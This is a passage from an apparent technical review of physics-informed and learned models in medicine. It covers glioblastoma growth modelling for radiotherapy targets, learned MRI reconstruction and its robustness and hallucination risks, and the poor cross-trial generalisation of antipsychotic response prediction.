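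A network could learn to draw such maps from the true cell density at many points in many brains, but measuring that would take tissue samples from normal-looking brain, which surgeons rarely collect. *PREDICT-GBM* (Zimmer, Weidner and colleagues, 2026) lists the missing reference data outside the visible tumour among the main limits on testing such models. Pre-treatment scans are scarce too, because treatment starts so soon that most patients have only one set. Researchers use later scans, which show where the tumour came back, as a substitute label, although by then surgery, radiation and drugs have all affected where it could grow.

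### Growth and spread in one equation

With almost no labels, researchers rely on a growth equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(D\,\nabla u) + \rho\,u(1-u).$$

Here $u$ is the density of tumour cells at a given place and time, as a fraction of the most the tissue can hold. The left side is how fast the density changes. The first term on the right describes cells spreading from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate set by the diffusion coefficient $D$, which is higher in white matter. The second term describes cells multiplying, with growth rate $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.03 per day, cells at a density of 1% increase by almost 3% a day and double in about 23 days. Cells at a density of 50% increase by 1.5% a day, and growth stops when the density reaches 100%. A boundary condition keeps the cells inside the brain.

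This is the Fisher–KPP equation. It describes a tumour much more crudely than the equations of blood flow describe blood flow, because it reduces the tumour's biology to two constants.

Those constants have opposite effects on how far a tumour extends beyond its visible edge. In uniform tissue, the edge of a mature tumour advances at a speed of $2\sqrt{D\rho}$, and the density beyond it falls off over a distance proportional to $\sqrt{D/\rho}$. For example, a tumour with $D = 0.1$ mm² per day and $\rho = 0.03$ per day advances at the same speed as one with $D = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.01$, about 0.11 mm a day or 4 cm a year. But $\sqrt{D/\rho}$ is 1.8 mm for the first and 5.5 mm for the second, so the second extends three times as far beyond its visible edge.

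### One scan and three unknowns

The age of the tumour, $T$, is also unknown. Measuring time as a fraction of that age, $s = t/T$, turns the equation into

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial s} = \nabla\cdot(DT\,\nabla u) + \rho T\,u(1-u).$$

$D$, $\rho$ and $T$ appear only in the products $DT$ and $\rho T$. A tumour with $D = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.03$ that has grown for 300 days therefore looks the same as one with $D = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.015$ that has grown for 600 days. The same problem arises with the resistance and compliance of an artery. A second scan at a known date would distinguish the two tumours. For radiotherapy the products are enough, because the planner needs the tumour's density on the day of the scan. They also predict the tumour's shape when it is 20% older, but not the date when it will reach that age.

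Two types of MRI supply the two pieces of information needed to estimate the two products. A scan with a contrast agent highlights the tumour core, and a FLAIR scan also shows the swelling around it. Researchers assume that the edge of each region is where the cell density crosses a threshold, typically about 60% for the core and 35% for the swelling. The distance between the two outlines then indicates how steeply the density falls, and their size provides the second piece of information. The swelling is the weak point because it can have causes other than tumour cells.

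### Fitting the network to a patient

*Personalized Predictions of Glioblastoma Infiltration* (Zhang, Ezhov and colleagues, 2024) estimates these products with a PINN. The network takes a position in the brain and a time, and outputs the cell density at that point and time. It has about 50,000 weights and represents one patient's tumour.

The program first fits a standard map of white and grey matter to the patient's scan. It then treats the tumour as a sphere, which makes the equation quick to solve, and looks up the constants that give a sphere whose core and swelling radii roughly match the patient's. Next, a conventional solver uses these constants to solve the full equation in the patient's brain anatomy, which takes one or two minutes. Zhang and colleagues call the result the characteristic solution.

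In pretraining, the network learns to reproduce the characteristic solution while keeping the residual of the growth equation small at 20,000 collocation points. Most of these points are near the tumour's centre and at early times, where the density changes fastest. The network then starts fitting the patient's scans with weights that already describe a plausible tumour, instead of random ones.

In fine-tuning, the patient's scans replace the characteristic solution. The loss is

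$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PDE}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{scan}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{range}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PDE}}$ is the physics loss for the growth equation, now at 5,000 points. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{scan}}$ compares the predicted outlines with the real ones. For each outline, the program converts the density $u$ into a number between 0 and 1,

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(u-u_c)}},$$

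where $u_c$ is the threshold, and takes the squared difference from 1 inside the outline and from 0 outside it. With a threshold of 0.35, a density of 0.45 gives 0.88 and a density of 0.25 gives 0.12. The smooth step is necessary because training needs slopes. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{range}}$ penalises implausible constants. The initial condition needs no loss term because Zhang and colleagues built it into the formula for the output.

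Training adjusts the weights together with the two products, the place where the tumour started and the two thresholds. The penalty applies only when a product moves more than 25% from its starting value. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a PET scan, which shows the tumour's metabolism, but it barely changed the results. This is useful because many hospitals don't offer this type of PET.

Pretraining took 38 minutes per patient on average, and fine-tuning took 4.5 minutes. An earlier Bayesian method by Lipková and colleagues could take days, but it also gave a range for each constant, which the PINN does not. Zhang and colleagues tried to save time by pretraining one network for all patients, but this did not work well because tumours differ too much in scale.

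The PINN only estimates a few constants, and the final density map comes from running the conventional solver with them. On a simulated tumour with a known answer, the solver's mean squared error was about a quarter of the network's, because the network had fitted noise in the scan.

### Simulated tumours and 24 patients

Zhang and colleagues simulated eight tumours, added noise, and checked whether the method could recover the constants from the outlines alone. The estimated growth product was always within about 3% of the true value, but the diffusion product was off by up to 23%. In the last six tumours, the true diffusion product ranged from 0.76 to 1.02 times the starting guess, but the estimates varied little with it, all falling between 0.89 and 0.93. The unknown thresholds may explain this, because a tumour that spreads further but is cut off at a higher density can have nearly the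 same outline. In the three tumours with the largest overestimates of diffusion, the threshold for the swelling was also overestimated.

The same weakness shows up in real patients. For four of the eight patients Lipková and colleagues had already studied, the two methods fitted the scans about equally well but gave clearly different diffusion products. Planners need this constant most, because diffusion largely determines how far the invisible cells reach.

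The 24 real patients included 16 from a hospital in Munich. To measure how well the predicted outlines matched the scans, Zhang and colleagues used the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. The characteristic solution averaged 0.59 for the core and 0.41 for the core with swelling. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.70 and 0.69. These scores only measure how well the method fit outlines it had already used.

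Tumour recurrence is a better test. Zhang and colleagues defined a personal target as everywhere the predicted tumour density was above 1%, and compared it with the American 20 mm margin in the 11 patients who had both types of MRI at recurrence. The personal targets were smaller or similar in size and covered a similar share of the recurrence. Only the size counts as a finding, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 1% cut-off to match the margin's coverage. In one patient, the personal target was less than half the size of the margin and covered 66% of the recurrence, while the margin covered 88%.

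Each patient gets a separate network, so the equation, rather than the network, has to hold for the next patient. The equation has no term for a tumour pushing the brain aside or for dead tissue at the tumour's centre, and it assumes that the tumour grew from a single point. More training cannot correct these omissions or that assumption.

### Loosening the equation

In *Individualizing glioma radiotherapy planning*, Balcerak, Weidner and colleagues (2025) allow the tumour density to depart somewhat from the equation to fit the patient's scans. Their method, GliODIL, stores the density at about 21 million grid points in space and time and adjusts these values directly, without a neural network. The loss combines the equation's residual, computed from neighbouring grid points, with the mismatch to the scans.

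Balcerak and colleagues set the weight on the residual using 100 simulated tumours, half of which had grown from several starting points, breaking the assumption of a single origin. The method could not reproduce those tumours when the weight was high and fitted the noise when it was low, so they chose a value in between. They did not use any patient's recurrence to make this choice, which makes the later test on patients more trustworthy.

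The test of GliODIL covered 152 people from one Munich hospital. For each patient, every method's target had the same volume as a 15 mm margin, so none could score higher just by irradiating more brain. GliODIL covered 67.8% of the recurrence on average, counting any swelling as part of the recurrence, and the margin covered 63.6%. In the 58 patients with PET scans, the figures were 72.9% and 70.0%.

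Balcerak and colleagues also ran the equation strictly, estimating its constants in three ways, including with GliODIL. On the whole recurrence, the resulting targets did about as well as the margin. They did worse than the margin on the part that lights up with contrast agent, which is the surest sign of active tumour. Adding PET made no significant difference.

This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who prefer a solution that follows the equation strictly to one that departs from it to fit the scan. But their evidence comes from simulated tumours, which obey the equation exactly, so any departure from it is an error. Real tumours don't obey it exactly, and some of what looks like noise in the scan may be the tumour.

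### Comparison with a margin of equal volume

The broadest comparison so far, published by Zimmer and colleagues in September 2026, covers 243 patients from three collections. Each method's target again has the same volume as one drawn with a 15 mm margin. The table shows the average share of the contrast-enhancing recurrence that fell inside the target.

| Method | What determines the target | Coverage |
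|---|---|---|
| Uniform margin | Distance from the tumour core | 77.3% |
| PINN of Zhang and colleagues | Growth equation, fitted to the patient | 78.0% |
| LOTI | Smooth spread from the visible tumour, fitted to the patient | 78.5% |
| GliODIL | Growth equation and scans, fitted to the patient | 78.9% |
| U-Net | Recurrences in other patients | 79.4% |
| Learn-Morph-Infer | Network trained on simulated tumours | 67.2% |
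| nnU-Net | Recurrences in other patients | 59.1% |

Only GliODIL and the U-Net beat the margin by a statistically significant amount. Zimmer and colleagues trained the U-Net, an image-processing network with no growth equation, on up to 197 patients at a time and always tested it on other patients. This purely data-driven method did at least as well as the best physics-based one. The nnU-Net, a standard design that the team used as a baseline, also learned only from data but did far worse than the margin. The U-Net's final score gives 80% of the weight to distance from the tumour's centre and 20% to the network's output, but removing the distance part lowered coverage by only 0.7 points.

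Learn-Morph-Infer is the method most similar to the coronary network from Siemens, since it learned from simulated cases to estimate the constants directly from a scan. It covered 10 points less than the margin. The growth equation can't fully explain this, because the PINN uses the same equation. Learn-Morph-Infer does not adjust its estimates to the patient afterwards, and in the study by Balcerak and colleagues, its constants fitted the patients' scans noticeably worse than those of the other methods.

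The gains over the margin are small. The median recurrence measured 5.6 cm³, so a gain of two percentage points in coverage is about 0.1 cm³. For many patients, the margin and a model covered the same share of the recurrence, often all of it. The U-Net raised coverage by at least five percentage points in 19% of patients and GliODIL in 17%. The models helped most when the centre of the recurrence was 15 to 30 mm from that of the original tumour. Like the margin, they missed distant recurrences, and they did worse than the margin when a patient had several separate tumours.

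Even these gains may be partly an artefact of how software outlined the recurrences. Zimmer and colleagues also had expert-corrected outlines for 40 patients from a Spanish hospital. With those, the margin and GliODIL each covered 79.2%, and the U-Net covered 80.5%. GliODIL's advantage was 2.2 points in the Munich patients, who come from the collection that Balcerak and colleagues had used, but only 1.0 and 0.4 points in the other two collections. Some of the researchers behind the benchmark helped develop the PINN, GliODIL and the U-Net, but the code and data are open, so other groups can check the ranking.

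All these tests are limited because doctors had already irradiated a margin around every patient's tumour. A recurrence shows where cells survived the treatment, not necessarily where they were most numerous before it. A target based on a model would change where the dose goes, which might change where the tumour returns.

### Hospitals that share weights instead of scans

Sristy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Physics Meets Privacy* that every physics-informed study of tissue and tumours they cite trained and validated its model on data from a single site. They propose federated learning, in which each hospital trains a network on its own scans and sends only the weights to a central server, so no scan leaves its hospital. The server averages the weights and returns the result for another round of training.

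The experiment does little to fill the gap the paper describes. Its three "hospitals" are random portions of one public image collection, split by image, so slices from one patient could end up at different hospitals. The federated network classified the tumour type correctly in 91.4% of 559 test images, and a network trained on the pooled data did so in 90.0%. The difference is eight images, from a single training run.

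Sristy and colleagues acknowledge that the physics had no part in that result, because they trained the classifier separately from the PINN. The PINN was supposed to show how a tumour deforms the brain around it, using the equations for an elastic solid. But they had no measurements of movement, the equations contained no force from the tumour, and the boundary condition held the edge of the brain still. The only exact solution under those conditions is that nothing moves. A physics loss near zero is therefore no evidence of realistic deformation, since predicting no movement at all would also make the loss zero.

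Federated learning would also do little for a PINN fitted to one patient, which has no shared weights to average. It suits networks like the U-Net, which improve with more patients. For the growth equation, it matters more to test the fixed assumptions, such as the density thresholds, at many hospitals, and the benchmark's three collections are a start on this.

### Prospective trials

No prospective trial appears to have treated patients with targets drawn from the growth equation. Zimmer and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether better coverage would lengthen survival or reduce side effects, and that finding out would require full dose planning and a prospective study. *Treating the invisible target*, a planning study that uses the same type of equation, also uses existing images, from 157 patients treated in Moscow.

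Related ideas have reached clinical trials. In a pilot study, 20 patients received radiotherapy guided by machine-learning maps of where the tumour had spread. All 20 had the new treatment, so the study provides some evidence about safety but little about whether the maps helped. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Radiotherapy Planning for Glioblastoma*, a registered trial listed as not yet recruiting, is designed to raise the dose where a model trained on MRI features predicts recurrence. *Modified Target Delineation and Moderately Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for High-Grade Glioma* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with targets based on several types of MRI and the course of white matter tracts. The trial also changed the dose schedule, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new targets.

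## MRI reconstruction, where the physics is known

The equation that links an MRI image to the scanner's raw signal leaves out very little, unlike the growth equation for brain tumours, which omits much of the biology. The MRI equation holds for a child's knee as well as for an adult's brain. Researchers have used it to build networks that produce an image from a fraction of the usual measurements, but it cannot supply the measurements that the scanner skipped. Hospitals already use commercial versions of these networks.

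### From spatial frequencies to an image

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, broad and fine, each with its own strength, direction and position. An MRI scanner measures these patterns instead of pixels, and the table of its measurements is called k-space. The centre of k-space holds the broad patterns, which give overall brightness and contrast, and the outer parts hold the fine patterns, which give sharp edges. A standard calculation, the Fourier transform, turns a complete k-space into an image.

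The scanner fills k-space one line at a time. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that hardware limits how fast the magnetic fields can change, and so how fast the scanner can acquire each line. The main way to shorten a scan is therefore to acquire fewer lines. If each line takes half a second, 256 lines take 128 seconds and 64 lines take 32 seconds.

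Modern scanners record the signal with several receiver coils placed around the body. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, write the measurement from coil $i$ as

$$y_i = M F S_i\,x + \text{noise}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,n_c.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $S_i$ is a map of how strongly coil $i$ picks up the signal from each pixel, $F$ is the Fourier transform, $M$ is a mask that removes the lines the scanner skips, $y_i$ is the remaining data from coil $i$, and $n_c$ is the number of coils. $F$ is a fixed mathematical operation and the scanner's operator chooses $M$, so both are known exactly. $S_i$ depends on the patient's body and the position of the coils, so software has to estimate it, usually from a block of neighbouring lines at the centre of k-space that the scanner always records.

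### What 64 of 256 lines determine

Suppose the scanner measures every fourth line out of 256, using one coil that is equally sensitive everywhere. The true image contains a single spot of brightness 100 in row 40. Filling the 192 missing lines with zeros and applying the Fourier transform gives an image with four spots of brightness 25, in rows 40, 104, 168 and 232. The false copies are called aliasing. Any other division of the 100 among those four rows would have produced the same 64 lines, so the measurements alone can't determine which is correct.

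Extra coils help because each gives a differently weighted sum. Four coils with different enough sensitivities give four equations for the four unknown brightnesses. Hospitals have long used this method, called parallel imaging. But coils often have similar sensitivities, which amplifies noise. If one coil measures $a + 0.9b$ and another measures $0.9a + b$, the readings differ by only $0.1(a-b)$, so an error of 1 in either reading becomes an error of 10 in $a-b$. According to Darestani and colleagues, clinics often settle for a twofold speed-up.

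Going further requires an assumption about what images look like. Compressed sensing, the leading classical method, assumes that a few wavelets (small waves) are enough to describe the image, and searches for an image that meets this condition and fits the measurements. A trained network learns its assumption from earlier scans.

### Alternating between a network and the measurements

An unrolled network builds the measurement equation into its layers. It starts from a rough image, such as the one with four faint spots, and repeats two steps about ten times. In the first step, a small network cleans up the image and produces an improved version $z$. The second step, data consistency, has no need to learn the physics, because it applies the measurement equation directly:

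$$x_{\text{new}} = z - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} S_i^{*}F^{-1}M\left(MFS_i\,z - y_i\right).$$

The bracket is the mismatch between the data that $z$ would produce and the measured data. Applying $F^{-1}$ and $S_i^{*}$ (the complex conjugate of the sensitivity map) turns this mismatch into an image, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the step corrects it.

In the example, suppose the clean-up step outputs brightnesses of 90, 5, 5 and 5 in the four rows. They add up to 105, so the consistency step with $\eta = 1$ subtracts 1.25 from each, leaving 88.75 and three ghosts of 3.75. The next clean-up step can remove more of the ghosts. But if the clean-up step had put the 90 in row 104, the consistency step would still have subtracted 1.25 from each row. The physics guarantees only the total, so the learned part, helped by the other coils, has to find the right row.

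Training adjusts the clean-up steps together so that the final image matches the reference. Muckley and colleagues describe the finalist networks from an open competition in 2020, some of which had 10 or 12 rounds. The finalists had between 841,000 and 200 million weights, and training took one to three weeks.

### Training with and without complete scans

The label here is the image from a complete scan. Researchers produce the matching input by deleting lines from the same scan, so nobody has to annotate anything or put a catheter into a patient. This allowed New York University to release fastMRI, a public collection of raw data from thousands of knee and brain scans. For the 2020 competition, the organisers gave teams 6,405 brain scans for development and held back 894 others for the test.

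Complete scans are sometimes unavailable because a moving organ may change before the scanner has recorded every line, and because hospitals rarely keep raw data. Self-supervised training instead splits the measured lines into two groups. If the scanner measured 64 of 256 lines, the program might give the network 40 and compute the loss on the other 24. The 192 unmeasured lines never enter the loss for that patient, so the pattern of measured lines has to vary between patients or scans. Otherwise, training doesn't correct the network's output on lines that every scan skipped.

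Some methods need no training set. Darestani and colleagues describe fitting a network with random starting weights to a single patient's measurements and using its output as the image. The network's layered structure favours natural-looking images over noise, and this preference fills in what the scan did not measure. As with a PINN fitted to one patient, there are no training patients to memorise, but the only information about this patient comes from the incomplete scan. Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, found that the best such method they tried was less accurate than trained networks on familiar kinds of scan and had no consistent advantage on new ones. It also takes hundreds of steps for each image, whereas a trained network needs a single pass.

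### Instability tests and the replies

The first prominent warning came from Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They tested four MRI networks and two CT networks, using a search program to find tiny changes to the image that would alter each network's output as much as possible. Almost invisible changes caused severe artefacts in several networks but did not noticeably affect classical methods based on compressed sensing.

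They also added playing-card symbols and letters to images, as stand-ins for a small tumour. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost the symbols completely. A heart MRI network trained without such symbols reproduced them well, but it was highly unstable in the first test. In a third test, some networks produced worse images when given more lines than in training. This matters because some scanners let the user change the speed-up for each scan.

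The comparison with classical methods was uneven, because the search had targeted the networks. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same kind of search against a classical method and found a learned one more robust. Darestani and colleagues designed separate changes for each method, using ten knee images, and found that those designed for compressed sensing damaged its images but barely affected a standard network. They caution that the search may not find the worst change for every method, so the results cannot rank the methods.

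Their other experiment is closer to what happens when a hospital installs such software. They trained the networks and tuned the untrained methods on the fastMRI knee scans, then tested all of them on 18 knee scans from Stanford. All the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy, including compressed sensing, which has only one setting to tune. The method that was best on the fastMRI scans was also best on the Stanford scans. The same was true when they moved from knees to brains, although the trained networks left aliasing in some images. On 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, the methods with better overall scores also reproduced the abnormalities better.

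This is good evidence against the claim that learned methods are uniquely fragile, but it does not show that they are safe. Darestani and colleagues had to adjust the resolution of the Stanford data by hand before their best network, an unrolled design called VarNet, worked properly, and a hospital would have to notice the problem before it could make a similar adjustment.

### Details that vanish or appear

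The fastMRI competitions included tests for clinically important errors. The 2019 competition received 33 entries, and radiologists judged the best of them (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, 2020). Muckley and colleagues write that all the entries began to miss abnormalities at an eightfold speed-up. Darestani and colleagues report that, in one knee, every network failed to reproduce a meniscus tear that might have needed surgery.

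The 2020 competition asked radiologists to rank images by how well they showed disease. The review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* reports that the organisers found false but realistic-looking features in images from many of the top networks. Some made abnormal structures look normal. The competition's automatic score, structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, did not reflect these errors.

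Checking agreement with the measurements does not catch them either. In the single-coil example, moving the spot from row 40 to row 104 leaves the mismatch at exactly zero. Changes that have no effect on the measurements form the null space. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, point out that erasing a lesion or inventing a vessel in the null space does not change the result of this check, and that the null space grows as the scanner skips more lines. With many coils the null space may be small, but some changes still alter the data by less than the noise, and these are almost as hard to detect.

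Average image scores miss small lesions for a simple arithmetical reason. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the mean squared error over the whole image in decibels (dB), and a fall of 10 dB means that the error is ten times as large. Mai and colleagues derive how much it changes if a lesion takes up a fraction $f$ of the brain and the squared error there is $r$ times the error elsewhere:

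$$|\Delta\text{PSNR}| = 10\log_{10}\left(1+f(r-1)\right).$$

A small stroke of 100 mm³, about 6 mm across, takes up 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if the squared error there is 100 times as large as elsewhere, the PSNR falls by only 0.03 dB. Competing methods often differ by a decibel or more, so researchers would hardly notice the drop. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that reported both a fidelity score and radiologists' assessments of the same data. They worked mainly from abstracts, so the true number could be higher. None of the self-supervised studies reported assessments by radiologists, although 47% mentioned hallucinations or unstable output.

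### New scanners, body parts and diseases

Training on a wider range of real scans makes networks more robust. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2023) trained networks on about 413,000 slices from 13 collections with different scanners, body parts and field strengths. On four collections left out of training, these networks clearly outperformed networks trained only on fastMRI, and they did no worse on fastMRI. Training for too long slightly improved results on familiar scans but made results on new ones sharply worse, much as happened with the blood pressure networks trained on PulseDB.

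Two of those four collections probably include patients seen in training. One contains side-view slices from 67 people, and the training data included top-view and front-view slices from the same collection, also listed as 67 people. The other, a low-field collection, lists 183 people in both the training and test parts. The overlap may have little effect, because memorising a person's whole anatomy is harder than memorising a diagnosis, but the remaining two collections are better evidence.

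Lin and Heckel also tested whether the training data needs to include people with disease. They trained one network on 4,500 brain images without abnormalities and another on the same images plus 2,500 with abnormalities. Both networks reproduced the abnormal regions about equally well by SSIM, whether the abnormalities were small or large. This is encouraging for rare diseases because it suggests that a network learns more about undoing aliasing than about what a healthy brain looks like. The result may not extend to conditions missing from fastMRI. Mai and colleagues found no named public dataset covering acute stroke or haemorrhage. *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* addresses stroke by training first on a large general collection and then on a smaller set of stroke scans.

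Shang and colleagues went further and trained on photographs of ordinary scenes. Their program treats two colour channels of a photograph as the real and imaginary parts of an MRI signal, multiplies them by randomly generated coil sensitivities, applies the Fourier transform, adds noise and deletes lines. The simulated measurement follows the physics of MRI even though the photographs don't show patients. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 1.1 million such examples. Unlike VarNet, the transformer has no built-in consistency step.

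One version of the network, SIM-Zero, trained on no patients. Another, SIM, also trained on the fastMRI brain scans. On eight collections outside its training data, SIM beat the next-best method by 1.06 to 3.95 dB, and SIM-Zero was only slightly behind. VarNet, trained on the fastMRI brain scans, scored up to 10.01 dB lower on the new collections than on that one, while SIM scored at most 5.64 dB lower. Part of both drops is probably due to noisier scans, which are more difficult for any method to reconstruct. VarNet would have been harder to beat if it had trained on the mixture of data that Lin and Heckel used.

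The transformer also did better than VarNet on new collections when both trained on the same simulated data. A network therefore didn't need the measurement equation built in to generalise, at least with a million training examples that obeyed the equation. *UEPS* (2026) suggests why building it in can even do harm. Only $F$ and $M$ in the equation are exact. A network has to estimate the coil sensitivities, its estimates become less reliable on unfamiliar scans, and the errors spread through every step that uses them.

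Simulated training data still has to match the conditions in which the network will be used. When Shang and colleagues left some patterns of skipped lines out of training, results on those patterns became much worse. Networks can also fail more severely than VarNet did. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports a test on brain images that differed from the training data in both body part and image type. Deep-JSense had a negative average PSNR in most cases, meaning its typical error was larger than the brightest signal in the image. Much of the evidence on robustness still comes from brains and knees, as *MosaicMRI* (2026) notes, although Shang and colleagues also tested spines, hearts, shoulders and feet.

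### Reader studies and commercial products

MRI reconstruction is closer to routine use than most of the other applications. The measurement equation is nearly exact, and complete scans easily provide a label for every pixel. Each new patient also contributes thousands of measurements of the image the network has to produce. In blood pressure estimation, by contrast, the equations of blood flow did not contain the sensor's signal, and a new patient's signal may not determine the pressure.

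Shang and colleagues had two radiologists rate scans of 50 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease, from a hospital in Shenzhen that had contributed no training data. At a 3.2-fold speed-up, the radiologists rated all of SIM's images good enough for diagnosis. At 5.1-fold, they rated 0% to 4% of its images as non-diagnostic, depending on the type of scan, compared with 66% to 100% of VarNet's. The radiologists judged image quality with the complete scan beside each image, so the study did not test whether they would have reached the right diagnosis from the faster scan alone.

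Van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) did test diagnosis, in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*. They trained a network with a data-consistency step on 312 prostate scans from New York and tested it on 120 new patients in Groningen. Eight radiologists rated how likely each patient was to have significant cancer, which 25 patients had. The reference was a biopsy or, for most of the patients without cancer, a low-risk scan result. The researchers shortened only the T2-weighted scans, which show the structure of the prostate. The full protocol also includes diffusion images, which show how freely water moves in the tissue.

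| | Standard scan | Three times faster | Six times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for T2-weighted images (min:s) | 3:18–8:40 | 1:06–2:53 | 0:33–1:27 |
| AUC, T2-weighted images alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUC, with diffusion images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Overall image quality, from 1 to 4 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

The radiologists liked the faster images at least as much as the standard ones, but the AUC fell. Although the fall was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$ for T2-weighted images alone), this is weak reassurance because the 95% interval for the loss at the sixfold speed-up reached 0.12. The threefold speed-up came from recording each line once instead of three times, so the network mostly had to remove noise. Only the sixfold version skipped additional lines. An earlier study from the same hospital, *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, used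 a cancer-detection program as a stand-in for radiologists. Reconstruction improved the SSIM at fourfold and eightfold speed-ups, but the program performed worse at diagnosis than it did on the standard images.

Scanner makers including Siemens, Philips and GE sell learned reconstruction, and AIRS Medical, a finalist in the 2020 competition, also has a product. The FDA has cleared Siemens's Deep Resolve, which halved scan times for 26 patients in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*. Four radiologists rated the images without knowing which method had produced them. In *Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested another network on 10 volunteers and 22 patients. It shortened a brain scan from more than nine minutes to about two.

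The published evidence for products in clinical use is thin. Fransen, Roest and colleagues (2025), in *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, identified 14 products and found no peer-reviewed study of clinical performance for four of them. They examined 21 articles on the other ten. Only four of the articles measured diagnostic performance prospectively, none did so in more than 100 patients, and none analysed invented features.

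Mai and colleagues describe one of the few direct comparisons in patients, between a two-minute brain protocol with learned reconstruction and the usual ten-minute one. Two radiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 pairs of scans and found no difference in overall quality. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was less visible on the fast scan, partly because the slices were thicker. The true rate of disagreement could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. The study also cannot show how often the fast scan would miss small strokes, because few of the patients would have had one.

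## Diseases without a governing equation: clinical rules and pretraining

A known equation relates an MRI image of the liver to the scanner's measurements, so a network can use it to make a good image from fewer measurements. But no equation leads from the image to a diagnosis of cirrhosis, the severe scarring that follows long-term liver damage. Most diagnosis and prognosis also lacks a governing equation. For example, no known differential equation predicts the chance that a drug will work from a patient's symptoms and blood tests. In these cases physics can at most constrain the measurement, and the step from measurement to outcome has to come from data on other patients or from what doctors already know.

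### Predicting who improves on an antipsychotic

More than half of people with schizophrenia who relapse do not respond well enough to medication, and doctors can't tell in advance who they are. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tested whether a model could identify them in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024). They used five trials with 194 sites on four continents, in which patients received either an antipsychotic drug or a placebo. Two trials covered adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the other three covered first-episode adults, older adults and teenagers. Of 1,962 people enrolled, 1,513 had symptom scores both at the start and after four weeks.

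The models predicted whether a patient would meet standard criteria for remission at four weeks, which 34% of patients did. They used 217 inputs, including age, psychiatric history, symptom scores, blood tests and whether the patient was taking the drug. The main model was an elastic net, a weighted sum of the inputs with a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets many of them to zero. Chekroud and colleagues repeated the analysis with random forests, and none of the models was a deep network. They registered the design in 2016, before they had access to the data.

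The table gives balanced accuracy for the elastic net, where guessing scores 0.50.

| Test patients | Average | Range | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

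The within-trial accuracy of 0.72, which the paper's abstract describes as high, comes from testing a model on the patients it was fitted to. On held-out patients from the same trial, accuracy is 0.60, which is already poor. Even that may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of 400 settings by their scores on those same held-out patients. Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 is therefore ordinary overfitting, and the move to another trial accounts for the rest.

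Each patient contributed a single outcome, so leakage between measurements of one person can't be the cause. Models trained on four trials, with 1,032 to 1,414 patients in total, did no better on the fifth trial than models trained on one. The pattern was the same with random forests and with three other definitions of improvement.

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. First, people with schizophrenia can be at very different stages of illness, so the trials may have enrolled different kinds of patients. But predictions carried over poorly even between the most similar trials. Second, the trials may have lacked the right information, such as patients' social circumstances, which had predicted outcomes after a first episode in earlier work. Third, the outcome may depend on the setting, for example on how a trial recruited and treated people. A model trained on one trial cannot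 learn the effect of the setting, because it is the same for everyone in that trial. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right, but the failure of pooling suggests that adding similar trials would not be enough.

Their proposed fixes include modelling the differences between trials and concentrating on patients for whom the choice of treatment matters most. They also suggest that a large health system could train a model on its own patients and test it on later ones. This would avoid moving the model to a new setting, but it would leave the model untested anywhere else. PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) reports Chekroud's view that prediction models built on small samples had generated more enthusiasm than they deserved.

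### Turning a clinical rule into a loss

Doctors may have a rule for a disease that has no governing equation. Suppose they agree that a patient with a very lumpy liver surface almost certainly has cirrhosis. Software scores the lumpiness $n$ from 0 to 1, and a network outputs the probability $p$ of cirrhosis. The rule could then be that $p \ge 0.8$ whenever $n > 0.7$, where both thresholds are invented for this example.

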